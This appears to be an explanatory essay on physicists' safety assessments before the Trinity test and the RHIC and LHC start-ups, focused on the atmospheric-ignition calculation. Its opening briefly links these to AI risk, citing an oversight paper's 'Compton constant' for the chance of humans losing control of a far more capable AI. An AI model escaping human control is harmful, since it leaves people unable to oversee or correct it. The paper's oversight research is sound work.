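# Physicists' safety assessments before risky experiments, from the Trinity test to the Large Hadron Collider, and what they imply for AI risk estimates

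## The three cases and the ideas needed to follow them

On three occasions, physicists have had to say before an experiment began whether it might destroy the Earth. The experiments were the first atomic bomb test, in New Mexico in 1945, and the start-up of two particle colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States in 2000 and the Large Hadron Collider on the French-Swiss border in 2008. Each time, physicists who worked on the project or were consulted by its laboratory said the chance was negligible or nil. All three experiments went ahead without destroying the Earth.

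In ordinary safety engineering, people learn from failures. An aviation regulator, for example, can count crashes and see whether a new rule reduces them. If the atmosphere had caught fire, nobody would have survived to learn from it, so the physicists had to argue from theory or from natural events that resembled the experiment. They produced a go-ahead assessment, which is a risk assessment that people make before taking a step and whose conclusion they then use to justify taking it.

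In July 2026 Alex Zhao, a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, warned that competition with China could push AI developers into taking excessive risks. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, which went ahead with its test despite the fear of igniting the atmosphere. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces his remark, along with others, from a petition by AI company staff. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) takes the physicists' calculation as a model. It calls the probability that people lose control of an AI far more capable than themselves the "Compton constant", after one of the physicists consulted in 1942.

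### The cases in order of date

In 1942, a group of theorists working on the bomb's design met at the University of California, Berkeley. There Edward Teller, who later worked to develop the hydrogen bomb, raised the possibility that an atomic explosion would start nuclear fusion in the surrounding air, and that the fusion would spread. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the project's future scientific director, took a train from Berkeley that summer to discuss the problem with Arthur Compton, who headed the project's laboratory at the University of Chicago, at Compton's holiday house in Michigan. Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, judged such a chain reaction very unlikely. The test took place on 16 July 1945 under the code name Trinity. The best-known written assessment,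 by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from 1946, the year after the test, and stayed secret until 1979. Accounts of what the physicists had on paper before the test therefore rely partly on reconstruction.

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. In 1999, as Brookhaven was preparing the machine, members of the public feared it could cause three kinds of disaster: a black hole that swallowed the Earth, a collapse of empty space into a different state, and a lump of exotic matter, called a strangelet, that converted everything it touched. Robert Jaffe and Wit Busza of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Frank Wilczek of the Institute for Advanced Study wrote the safety assessment, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*,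 and revised it in 2000, the year the collider started. It deals mostly with strangelets, because only that danger is specific to collisions between heavy nuclei.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, commissioned two safety assessments of the Large Hadron Collider, or LHC. A panel of independent experts, the LHC Safety Study Group, wrote the first in 2003. Over the next five years, theorists published a good deal about microscopic black holes, and Physics World reported that two opponents of the collider, Walter Wagner, a trained nuclear physicist, and his colleague Luis Sancho, had sued in Hawaii to stop it from starting. As the collider neared completion, CERN had a smaller group update the 2003 work. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) wrote the update, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*. Four of the five worked in CERN's own theory division, and the fifth,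 Igor Tkachev, worked at the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow. A committee of outside scientists that advises CERN's governing council endorsed the document, and CERN switched the collider on in September 2008.

### Fusion and cross sections

In nuclear fusion, two atomic nuclei come close enough together for the nuclear force, which is very strong but acts only over tiny distances, to bind them or rearrange their parts. Zhao wrote of igniting the atmosphere's oxygen, but the physicists worried most about a reaction between two nuclei of nitrogen, the main gas in air. Each nitrogen nucleus has seven protons and seven neutrons. The most energetic of the likely outcomes is a magnesium nucleus with twelve of each and a helium nucleus, or alpha particle, with two of each. This releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts (the electronvolt is the usual unit of energy for single particles),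 about two million times what a molecule of natural gas releases when it burns. If enough of that energy stayed in the nearby air, it would heat more nitrogen until it fused, and the reaction would sustain itself.

Nuclei contain positively charged protons, so they repel each other, and more strongly the closer they come. This repulsion creates an obstacle called the Coulomb barrier, which keeps nitrogen from fusing in everyday conditions. Heat helps to overcome it because nuclei in a hotter gas move faster and get closer before the repulsion turns them back. Quantum mechanics also allows a nucleus to pass through the barrier without enough energy to climb over it. The probability of this process, called tunnelling, is small but rises steeply with energy. Part of the question at Berkeley was therefore how hot the bomb would make the air and how readily nitrogen fuses at that temperature.

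Answering the second half of that question requires a cross section, the measure of how likely two particles are to react when they meet. Physicists express it as an area, as if each nucleus were a disc and every particle that hit the disc reacted. The unit is the barn, 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, which is about the area of a large nucleus seen face-on. A nucleus that moves at speed *v* through a gas with *n* nuclei per unit volume, each with cross section *σ*, will react on average *nσv* times per second. Doubling the cross section therefore doubles the rate at which fusion releases energy. The cross section changes with energy and, below the Coulomb barrier, can be far smaller than the nucleus's actual face-on area. Wiescher and Langanke point out that in 1945 nobody had measured it for the reactions in question.

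### Colliders and cosmic rays

The energy of a collision in a particle collider is small by everyday standards. Ellis and colleagues compare the energy of two protons colliding in the LHC to that of two mosquitoes colliding, and Jaffe and colleagues remark that hitting a fastball would be riskier than a collider experiment if danger depended on total energy. Collider collisions are unusual because they concentrate their energy in a space no larger than a nucleus, where it can create particles that ordinary matter does not contain. Each of the fears about colliders concerns something that such a collision might create.

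Similar collisions happen in nature. Cosmic rays are particles from outer space, mostly protons with some heavier nuclei, and they constantly strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars. Some carry far more energy than any accelerator can supply, but their energies can't be compared directly with those of colliding beams, because most cosmic rays hit a stationary target. When a moving proton strikes one at rest, much of its energy carries the debris forward, and only the remainder can make new particles. All the energy of two equal beams can make new particles when they meet head-on. To match a collision between two LHC protons of 7 × 10¹² electronvolts each, a cosmic-ray proton therefore needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, some 14,000 times as much as either, and detectors on Earth have recorded cosmic rays of 10²⁰ electronvolts.

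The cosmic-ray argument follows from this. If such collisions could cause a disaster, they would have done so long ago, because nature has made them in enormous numbers. The arithmetic also shows the argument's weak point, which is that a new particle from a cosmic-ray collision flies onward at high speed, whereas one from a collider may be nearly at rest and so could stay in the Earth. The reviewers of both machines had to address that difference.

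### Strangelets, vacuum decay and black holes

Protons and neutrons are made of smaller particles called quarks. Ordinary matter contains two types, the up quark and the down quark. Another type, the strange quark, is heavier, and the particles that contain it fall apart, typically within about a billionth of a second. Some theorists have nevertheless speculated that a lump with large and roughly equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks might be more stable than an ordinary nucleus. A small lump of this strange matter is called a strangelet, and nobody has observed one.

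Whether a strangelet would be dangerous depends largely on its electric charge. A positive strangelet would repel nearby nuclei, as nuclei repel each other, but a negative one would attract them. It could then absorb a nucleus, turn it into more strange matter, and go on to the next, until in the worst case it had converted the whole planet. Most physicists who have studied the question expect the charge to be positive, though Ellis and colleagues concede that no rigorous proof exists.

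Vacuum decay would destroy more than the Earth. In modern physics, empty space has a structure and may have more than one possible state, somewhat as water can be liquid or solid. Very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it, and then ice spreads through all of it. Several physicists have suggested that our space might likewise be metastable, meaning that it lasts a long time but is not in its lowest-energy state. A violent enough disturbance could then create a bubble of a lower-energy state. The bubble would grow at the speed of light, so no warning could travel ahead of it, and the forms of matter we know could not exist inside. Nothing in established physics requires space to be metastable, but physicists could not rule it out from theory alone when Brookhaven asked, which is why the counts of cosmic-ray collisions mattered so much in assessing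 this risk.

A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that not even light escapes. The ones astronomers observe are heavier than the Sun. According to Einstein's general relativity, gravity between two colliding protons is much too weak to make one. The fear about the LHC came from more speculative theories, in which space has extra dimensions that have noticeable effects only at very short distances. In some of these theories, gravity is strong enough at the LHC's energies that a collision could produce a microscopic black hole.

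Even then, physicists expect the black hole to vanish almost at once. Stephen Hawking argued in the 1970s that quantum effects just outside a black hole create pairs of particles, one of which falls in while the other escapes. The escaping particles, called Hawking radiation, carry off energy, so the hole loses mass, and it does so faster as it shrinks. Ellis and colleagues report that physicists broadly agree the effect is real, but that no experiment has been sensitive enough to detect it directly. The disaster scenario therefore requires that the extra dimensions exist and that Hawking radiation does not occur. A hole that did not evaporate might settle inside the Earth and slowly consume the planet.

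### Estimates, upper bounds and exclusions

A go-ahead assessment can end in a risk estimate, which is a figure for the catastrophe's probability; an upper bound, which is a figure that the probability does not exceed if the argument is right; or an exclusion, which is a verdict that the catastrophe cannot happen. People quote these as if they were interchangeable, and "one in a million" and "no more than one in a million" are especially easy to confuse.

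Suppose engineers open and close a valve three million times and it sticks three times. They estimate that it sticks once in a million cycles. Now suppose another valve goes through three million cycles and never sticks. If its probability of sticking in each cycle is *p*, the chance of a run that long without sticking is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent if *p* is one in a million and less if *p* is greater. So the engineers can say, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that *p* is at most one in a million, though it could be one in a billion or even zero.

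If the engineers continue to thirty million cycles, the valve that sticks will have stuck about thirty times, and its estimate will stay the same. If the other valve still has a clean record, its upper bound will drop to one in ten million because the engineers have more evidence, even though the valve has not changed. A high upper bound may therefore reflect a real danger or only a short test, and a reader cannot tell which from the number alone. Dropping the words "no more than" turns a limit on what the engineers know into a claim about how often the valve sticks.

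An exclusion needs no test run. The engineers might show that the spring in the valve pushes much harder than any friction that could hold it, and conclude that it cannot stick. This argument yields no probability, so if they have misjudged the spring, they have no estimate of how likely the valve is to stick. Upper bounds have a similar weakness, since the clean record does not support the bound if the valve in service meets conditions that it never met on the test bench.

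Jaffe and colleagues used both a bound and an exclusion. For vacuum decay, they started from an earlier count of about 10⁴⁷ cosmic-ray collisions comparable to Brookhaven's, all near enough and long enough ago for their effects to have reached us. The collider would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in its lifetime. They divided this number by the cosmic-ray count to bound the probability of disaster at 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Like the figure for the valve with the clean record, this is an upper limit, not anyone's estimate of the chance. Their overall verdict was an exclusion, that the feared mechanisms were "firmly excluded by compelling arguments". They did not consider the cosmic-ray numbers central to the case on strangelets, and warned that no limit is possible if one assumes arbitrarily bad physics. For the LHC, Ellis and colleagues also ended with an exclusion, finding "no basis for any conceivable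 threat".

Trinity is harder to classify. The figure of three in a million is sometimes repeated as an estimate of the risk and sometimes as the most risk Compton would have accepted. A limit on acceptable risk is neither an estimate of the risk nor a bound on it. The 1946 assessment gives no probability. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints part of the abstract, in which Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started" and, in the next sentence, that energy losses always exceed the gains. The second claim, if correct, rules out the chance that "likely" leaves open.

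## The atmospheric ignition calculation and its later checks

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller finished their report on atmospheric ignition in August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. It is usually called by its Los Alamos number, LA-602. They wanted to know whether air could keep burning at any temperature, so that the answer would also hold for bombs much larger than Trinity.

A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses energy. At an ignition temperature the two rates would be equal, and above it the reaction would feed itself. The three men calculated both rates over a range of temperatures and took the ratio, which they called the safety factor:

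*S*(*T*) = rate of energy loss at temperature *T* ÷ rate of energy production at temperature *T*

Wherever *S* is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out. The paper gives temperatures in millions of electronvolts (MeV), as nuclear physicists often do, because temperature reflects the typical energy of the particles in a gas. One MeV is about 11.6 billion degrees. The centre of the Sun, at about 15 million degrees, is a little above a thousandth of an MeV.

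### What nitrogen could supply

Nitrogen was the obvious fuel to worry about because the other nuclei in air, such as oxygen, carbon and argon, are more stable and would release relatively little energy.

Two nitrogen nuclei can react in several ways. They can merge completely into silicon, which releases the most energy, but this is rare, and gamma rays then carry the energy away through the air. Far more often, they emit a lighter particle, and the energy released depends on which one. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed that every reaction released 17.7 MeV, the yield of the reaction that produces magnesium and an alpha particle, though many reactions would release less. This followed their policy of "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable".

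They relied on this policy most for the cross section, which nobody had measured. They assumed that two nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch. The centres of two touching nuclei are about 8 × 10⁻¹³ centimetres apart, so they took the cross section to be the area of a disc with that radius, about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, or 2 barns. In one version of the calculation they used 2 barns at every energy, as if the Coulomb barrier did not exist. In the other they used it only for collisions above the barrier energy of about 8.6 MeV, and below that they multiplied it by the tunnelling probability that the physicist George Gamow had worked out in 1928.

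Two barns was a sensible ceiling, although in 1946 no measurement supported it. Cross sections can be much larger than nuclei. Slow neutrons react with some elements as if the nuclei were thousands of times their real size, because a slow neutron's quantum wavelength is far larger than a nucleus. But nitrogen nuclei with enough energy to cross the barrier have wavelengths shorter than their own diameter, so it is reasonable to assume that they react only when they come close enough to touch.

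To find the rate of energy production, the three physicists averaged the reaction rate *nσv* over all the speeds in a gas at temperature *T*. The angle brackets below stand for this average. Each reaction uses two nuclei, so half of the 17.7 MeV counts towards each of them:

*G* = ½ *n*⟨*σv*⟩ × 17.7 MeV

If *n* is 4 × 10¹⁹ nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre and *σ* is a constant 2 barns, the rate is 0.42√*T* MeV per microsecond for each nucleus, with *T* in MeV. This gives 0.42 MeV per microsecond at *T* = 1 MeV and 1.3 at 10 MeV.

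The three also considered other fuels. Air normally contains little hydrogen, but a bomb that heated the sea could raise clouds of steam, and hydrogen nuclei (single protons) can react with nitrogen. They expected this reaction to have a cross section of about 1 barn at high energies, so the 2 barns they had already allowed for nitrogen would cover it. The fragments of one fusion might also react with more nitrogen. They had some data on this from experiments that fired neutrons at nitrogen and found cross sections of about an eighth of a barn even at the peaks.

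### What the air would lose

At such temperatures, air is a gas of bare nuclei and free electrons. An electron that passes close to a nucleus swerves and emits an X-ray. Physicists call this bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". Air is largely transparent to these X-rays, so they escape the heated region and carry energy away.

If the region were large enough to trap the X-rays, the air would still cool, because heating radiation to a high temperature takes a great deal of energy. Batzel (1975) wrote in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* that if all the nitrogen in a volume of air fused and the energy stayed there, matter and radiation would settle at less than 0.0015 MeV, with over 99 per cent of the energy in radiation. A simple calculation gives a similar temperature. Fusing all the nitrogen in a cubic centimetre of air would release about 3.5 × 10²⁰ MeV. Radiation in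 the same space holds about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ *T*⁴ MeV, with *T* now in thousandths of an MeV, so the two amounts are equal when *T* is about 1.4, or 0.0014 MeV. Air that shared its heat with its own radiation would be thousands of times cooler than the temperatures at which nitrogen burns well.

The dangerous case is therefore one in which the nuclei stay much hotter than everything around them. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller allowed for this by giving nuclei and electrons separate temperatures. A moving particle loses energy most easily to one of similar mass, just as a billiard ball loses more energy to another billiard ball than to a ping-pong ball. The fragments of a fusion reaction therefore heat other nuclei first, while the electrons warm up more slowly and radiate energy as they do. For each nuclear temperature, the three calculated the electron temperature at which the electrons would radiate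 energy as fast as they received it. This was much lower than the nuclear temperature. Because cooler electrons radiate less, using separate temperatures reduced the calculated losses and left a smaller safety margin than a single temperature would have.

The energy-loss half of the calculation had better support than the fusion half. In *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, Wiescher describes secret wartime experiments with electrons and radiation at an accelerator at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana. He concludes that the experiments confirmed Compton's estimates of the energy loss, based partly on results the experimenters published later.

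The safety factor falls as the air gets hotter. In relatively cool air, nitrogen nuclei rarely tunnel through the barrier, and losses are thousands of times larger than gains. As the temperature rises, the barrier matters less, so fusion speeds up enormously. The losses grow more slowly because hot electrons take up energy from the nuclei less readily. Wiescher quotes the passage in which the three physicists called this "disquieting". The factor reaches its minimum, about 1.6, just above 10 MeV. At that point each nucleus would gain about 1.3 MeV per microsecond from fusion and lose about 2.1.

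A ratio of 1.6 is a thin margin for a calculation that relies on an unmeasured cross section. Energy production is proportional to the cross section, so a true value above 3.2 barns would have pushed the ratio below 1. The three physicists had reason to think that the true value was lower than 2 barns, but if they were wrong, they needed another reason to believe that the air could not burn.

### How much air a bomb would have to heat

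To ignite the atmosphere, a bomb would have to heat a large enough region of air. If the region is too small, the reaction fragments that should keep it hot escape into the cold air around it. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse to form magnesium, the alpha particle carries away about 15 of the 17.7 MeV released. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller estimated that this particle would travel 57 metres, so they considered a sphere of that radius, which holds about 780,000 cubic metres of air.

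Heating that sphere to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of bomb material if all the energy went into the air. But a fission bomb gives off most of its energy as radiation, and the three physicists thought that at most 1 per cent could heat the air in this way. This raises the requirement to 150 million kilograms. Trinity released about as much energy as the complete fission of one kilogram, so the heating would take about 150 million Trinity bombs exploding together in one place.

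Two things weaken this protection. The first is the hydrogen bomb, which Teller was already planning. A bomb that burns deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, loses less energy to radiation because deuterium nuclei have only a small charge and barely deflect passing electrons. The second is that two nitrogen nuclei can instead react to form one carbon and one oxygen nucleus. These heavy fragments stop within about 7 metres, so the smallest sphere that could hold their energy has only about one five-hundredth of the volume. But this reaction releases only about 10.5 MeV, so if every reaction went this way, the lowest safety factor would rise from 1.6 to about 2.7.

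In their abstract, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote that a bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, equal to a cube ten metres on each side, to ignite the air. Even then, they argued, the fire would be stopped by Compton scattering, in which X-rays collide with electrons. X-rays leave a small fireball without hitting anything, but in a large one they run into electrons on the way out. When the electrons are very hot, the X-rays usually gain energy in these collisions and so carry off more heat. Air would therefore fail to burn in a small region because the fragments escape, and in a large one because the radiation takes away even more energy. They estimated that a fire that did start would go out after a few hundred metres, a short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

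### The authors' doubts

In their abstract, the three called a chain reaction in air impossible. On the last page they were less confident. They wrote that their arguments made it "unreasonable to expect" that the reaction could spread, and they listed their remaining concerns.

They had treated the fire as a simple flat front moving through the air, but conceded a "distant possibility" that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself. Their calculation did not cover this case, so a large safety factor for the flat front is only weak evidence that more complicated burning would die out.

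They also wrote that a fire which burned out within a few hundred metres might still be catastrophic worldwide, because of the shock to the ground and the radioactive contamination. Simple arithmetic supports their concern. Fusing all the nitrogen within 300 metres would release about 1.5 million megatons, some 30,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. A safety factor above 1 at every temperature rules out this limited fire too, but the three evidently did not rely on it completely.

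Finally, they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations. Weapons designers had strong reason to take this seriously, since they were about to build bombs hundreds of times more powerful.

### Measuring nitrogen at Oak Ridge

President Truman announced in January 1950 that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. The following year, Teller asked the physicist Gregory Breit and his group to rework the ignition problem from first principles. They found better ways to treat parts of the problem and came to essentially the same conclusion. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) reproduces a comment describing this work by Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons. Wellerstein doubts that Teller expected any danger, but Teller did think a second calculation was worth the trouble.

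Physicists could get the missing cross section only by firing nitrogen at nitrogen. A short history by Y-12, the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that had separated uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, describes how this was done. Alexander Zucker arrived there in August 1950 with a new doctorate, and by November he and a colleague, Royce Jones, had a working source of nitrogen ions with three electrons missing. The energy an ion can reach in a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles along a spiral path in a magnetic field, rises with the square of its charge, so these ions could reach nine times the energy of ions missing only one electron. Zucker then spent about nine months on a 63-inch cyclotron inside one of the magnets left over from uranium separation. He and Harry Reynolds used it to measure the cross section and concluded that it was too small for ignition to be a credible threat.

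The machine began operating in 1952, the year of Ivy Mike, the first full-scale test of a hydrogen device. According to the plant's account, Zucker's task was to find out whether a hydrogen bomb could ignite the air, but the experimenters may not have known this. Wiescher and Langanke report that Zucker recalled nobody telling them directly why the data were of interest, for security reasons.

They also report that the measured probability of fusion was smaller than the 1946 assumption. Wiescher, writing alone, instead says that Zucker confirmed Teller's estimates were correct. The two statements are consistent if the estimate was meant as an upper limit, and Wiescher calls it crude but probably reliable as one. So the touching-distance rule had erred on the safe side, as the three physicists intended. It took some six years before anyone could show that they were right about the most important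 number in their argument.

Later experiments tested the tunnelling correction too. Batzel cites 1974 measurements of nitrogen-nitrogen reactions at energies near the barrier, in which the cross section fell at lower energies much as Gamow's theory predicts. For real bombs, this decline matters more than the cross section's peak value. Wiescher and Langanke note that bombs heat the surrounding air to only a few million degrees, where the nuclei that fuse have energies of a few hundred thousand electronvolts, far below the barrier.

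### Dudley, Bethe and the Livermore computers

The physicist H. C. Dudley publicly raised the question again in November 1975 in "The Ultimate Catastrophe," an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He drew on a 1959 magazine interview in which Compton had apparently given odds for igniting the atmosphere, and he wanted someone to redo the calculations on modern computers.

Bethe answered him in the same magazine. Horgan quotes Bethe as saying there was "no chance whatever" of a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere, and as complaining that people who opposed nuclear war had enough good reasons without a false one. Bethe had been more sympathetic to the public's worry in 1946, when he wrote in the *Bulletin*, a few months before the Los Alamos report, that concern about chain reactions in air and water was "very well taken" and needed detailed examination (Bethe, 1946). By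 1975 he could cite measured cross sections and two decades of hydrogen bomb tests.

Batzel, who directed the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, a weapons laboratory in California, sent his comments on the article to the government agency in charge of nuclear weapons that December. His letter is short and rather scornful of Dudley, but his laboratory had done roughly what Dudley asked for. Its physicists simulated a bomb of 375 megatons, more than seven times the largest ever tested, that released its energy in a small fraction of a microsecond. Above the barrier, they set the nitrogen cross section at five times the touching-distance value. Below it, they ignored nearly all of the fall-off, keeping the cross section at 1 barn down to 5,000 electronvolts. For the other reactions, they used cross sections ten to a thousand times the measured values. The reaction still died out after adding less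 than 2.5 per cent to the bomb's energy.

A fivefold cross section would cut the lowest safety factor of 1946 from 1.6 to about 0.3, well into the range where ignition would be expected. The simulated air still did not burn, because radiation quickly cooled the region around the bomb. The argument from bomb size therefore held up, although the argument from the safety factor alone would have failed. The result also bears on the fear that a fire could do worldwide harm before it stopped. An extra 2.5 per cent on top of a 375-megaton explosion would add little to the harm from the explosion itself.

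Batzel also addressed a more complicated kind of burning that the 1946 report had left open. The physicist McNally had proposed a chain reaction in which fast particles from one reaction set off the next directly, without first heating the surrounding air. Arguments based on temperature could not rule out such a chain. Experimenters had measured the two reactions it depended on and found no cross section above a quarter of a barn, which Batzel put at less than a tenth of what a chain would need. The particles also slow down quickly in air, and side reactions absorb them. His colleagues ran further simulations without assuming that the particles' speeds were distributed like those in a gas at a single temperature, and the reactions still died away.

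The letter also cites evidence from stars. Some contain nitrogen at high temperatures and have had billions of years to burn it. If nitrogen fused much more readily than theory allows, Batzel argued, astronomers should have seen the effects, and they have not. This argument relies on observations of nature and doesn't depend on any computer at Livermore. Defenders of particle colliders later argued in a similar way from cosmic rays.

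Batzel, writing in 1975, lists the 1946 report in his references as declassified in February 1973, so the 1979 date that Wiescher and Langanke give for its declassification is too late. Dudley and his critics could therefore have consulted the original calculation.

### What it would take to burn the sea

Water is about a thousand times denser than air and full of hydrogen, so the underwater tests that began in 1946 raised the question again. Vice Admiral William Blandy, who commanded them, assured the public that the bomb would not start a chain reaction in the water. Wiescher explains that ordinary seawater is a poor fuel because protons rarely react with oxygen and release little energy when they do.

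Deuterium fuses far more easily than ordinary hydrogen, but only about one hydrogen atom in six thousand in the sea is deuterium. The Livermore physicists modelled a 500-megaton explosion in seawater with more than a hundred times the real concentration of deuterium. Fusion added 0.006 per cent to the energy. According to Batzel, the reaction did not spread even in pure heavy water, in which all the hydrogen is deuterium.

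His letter lists a paper by two Livermore physicists, Lowell Wood and Thomas Weaver, as in preparation. Weaver and Wood (1979), in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, worked out what properties an atmosphere or ocean would need for a nuclear detonation to travel through it indefinitely. They considered two kinds of detonation, one in which the burning matter and its radiation have similar temperatures and one in which the matter is much hotter than its radiation, and they included chain reactions. They concluded that neither the Earth's atmosphere nor its oceans could sustain such a detonation "under any circumstances".

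They did find conditions under which the sea on another planet would burn. The water would need about one deuterium atom for every 300 hydrogen atoms, twenty times the concentration on Earth, and igniting it would take an explosion of about 20 million megatons. Wellerstein's comment in Horgan gives 200 million megatons, apparently because of a unit conversion error. Even the smaller figure is 400,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever tested, the 50-megaton Soviet "Tsar Bomba" of 1961.

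The size of the explosion probably explains why this result differs from the Livermore simulation, in which pure heavy water would not burn. Twenty million megatons is 40,000 times what the earlier physicists had used, and a much larger hot region holds its heat for longer. If size is the reason, the simulation showed only that a 500-megaton bomb was too small to ignite heavy water. The case that the real ocean would not burn is stronger, because its fuel is too dilute.

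Not all of these checks are independent. Weaver and Wood's paper grew out of work at the laboratory whose director, Batzel, had already answered Dudley and sent Wood a copy of his answer. The simulations came from a laboratory that designed nuclear weapons and had an interest in testing them. But Weaver and Wood published in *Physical Review A*, where any physicist could look for mistakes, and the cross sections came from several groups of experimenters.

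Later checks support the 1946 report's conclusion and show that its numbers were cautious. Its account of radiation losses was sound, and experiments later confirmed the cross section it assumed. It also assumed, in effect, that nothing more complicated than a simple burning front could sustain the reaction. That assumption still rests on calculation and on the failure of specific proposals such as McNally's, because nobody can list every possible way for air to burn. Wiescher and Langanke note that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller left out a reaction in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. By the 1960s bomb tests had doubled the proportion of that carbon in the atmosphere. The omitted reaction had no bearing on ignition, but the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo test overlooked a reaction that did affect the outcome.

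## What was said before Trinity: testimony and the three-in-a-million figure

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller's report is dated 14 August 1946, more than a year after the Trinity test, so nobody who approved the test could have read it. Popular accounts often make this sequence unclear. *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, in Nautilus, mentions the report without a date in the middle of the wartime story, so a reader would think it was the work that cleared the test. Jason Matheny made the opposite mistake while he directed CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, when he wrote that physicists did the calculations only after Trinity.

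On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Wellerstein mentions an earlier, unpublished report that Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote in 1943. He has found references to it under the number LA-001 but has never seen it. He finds the number suspicious because somebody may have confused the report with LA-1, the *Los Alamos Primer*, a set of introductory lectures on the bomb.

Better evidence comes from a letter Teller wrote on 31 October 1945, fifteen weeks after the test, to Enrico Fermi, who had built the first nuclear reactor. Teller referred to the "conclusions" about ignition that he and his colleagues had relied on when they tested the first bomb. Bethe also recalled that Teller had assigned Konopinski to the problem at Los Alamos. But without the 1943 paper, nobody can tell how much of the 1946 argument already existed, or how large a safety margin the physicists thought they had.

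### Berkeley and Michigan, 1942

Accounts of how the question arose rest on memory, mostly Bethe's and Compton's. Bethe gave his fullest account in a 1991 interview, the transcript of which appears in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015). Bethe recalled that perhaps eight physicists were meeting at Berkeley. Teller was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of a fission bomb would ignite a vessel of deuterium, and the group believed this might be very easy. Teller then asked what the same heat would do to the nitrogen in the air.

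Physicists who thought deuterium would ignite easily naturally asked whether air might ignite too. They later learned that deuterium is very hard to ignite with a fission bomb. Wellerstein treats that difficulty as a kind of answer, since a reaction that designers struggle to start on purpose with the best available fuel is unlikely to start by accident in air.

Bethe remembered Oppenheimer getting "quite excited" and going off to tell Compton. Bethe worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other and found it "incredibly unlikely". By his account, Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he came back. In a 1982 interview that Nautilus quotes, Bethe said he "didn't believe it from the first minute" and that in Oppenheimer's place he would not have bothered to make the trip.

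Compton described the visit in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*. He drove Oppenheimer to a lake where they could talk in secret. Both feared that German scientists were building a bomb, and they decided to continue the American work while the theorists tried to find out how great the danger was. The Nautilus article dates the meeting to July 1943, but this is probably a mistake, because Bethe places it during the Berkeley discussions in 1942.

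Bethe's account is physically plausible but may oversimplify the history. In a comment that Horgan published in 2023, Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was tired of the subject by 1991 and played down both the work and the concern that remained in 1945. Oppenheimer, after all, crossed half the country by train to discuss the problem.

### Three in a million

The three-in-a-million figure reached the public in 1959 in "The Bomb – the End of the World?", an article by the Nobel Prize-winning novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck presented it as a conversation with Compton. Science Musings (1992) quotes Compton as having written that ignition would be "the ultimate catastrophe" and that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind, and Buck has him say almost the same words. Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place,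 because so many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir.

The number comes near the end, in a passage that Inside Science reprints. Buck wrote that Compton told her he would not proceed with the project if calculation showed that the chance of vaporising the Earth was more than "approximately three in one million". She added that calculation "proved the figures slightly less", and that the project continued.

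In the first sentence, Buck attributes a limit to Compton. In the second, she implies an estimate in her own voice, without naming anyone who calculated it. It would also be a remarkable coincidence if the calculated chance had come out just under the limit.

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, examined the safety arguments for particle colliders in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000). He could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced the three-in-a-million figure. He points out that the 1946 report contains no estimate of the risk and no results from which anyone could derive one. To turn their safety factor into a probability, the three physicists would have had to estimate how likely their cross section and other assumptions were to be wrong, and by how much, which they did not try to do. The lost 1943 report might have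 done so, but Bethe remembered Konopinski's work as a demonstration that ignition was impossible, which suggests that it did not give a probability.

Kent nevertheless thinks Compton probably gave Buck the number. Compton lived until 1962 and, as far as Kent knows, never corrected her, though a correction would have been easy and the article made him look as if he had gambled with humanity. This inference is reasonable but not strong. People often let newspaper errors stand, and Kent reports that the article caused no controversy, so Compton had no critics to answer.

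Bethe explained the number differently each time. When Dudley revived it in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 1991 he told Horgan that the fear had stayed in Compton's mind because Compton had seen neither Bethe's calculations nor Konopinski's much better ones. In April 2000 Kent asked him about it through another physicist, Kurt Gottfried, and Bethe answered that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

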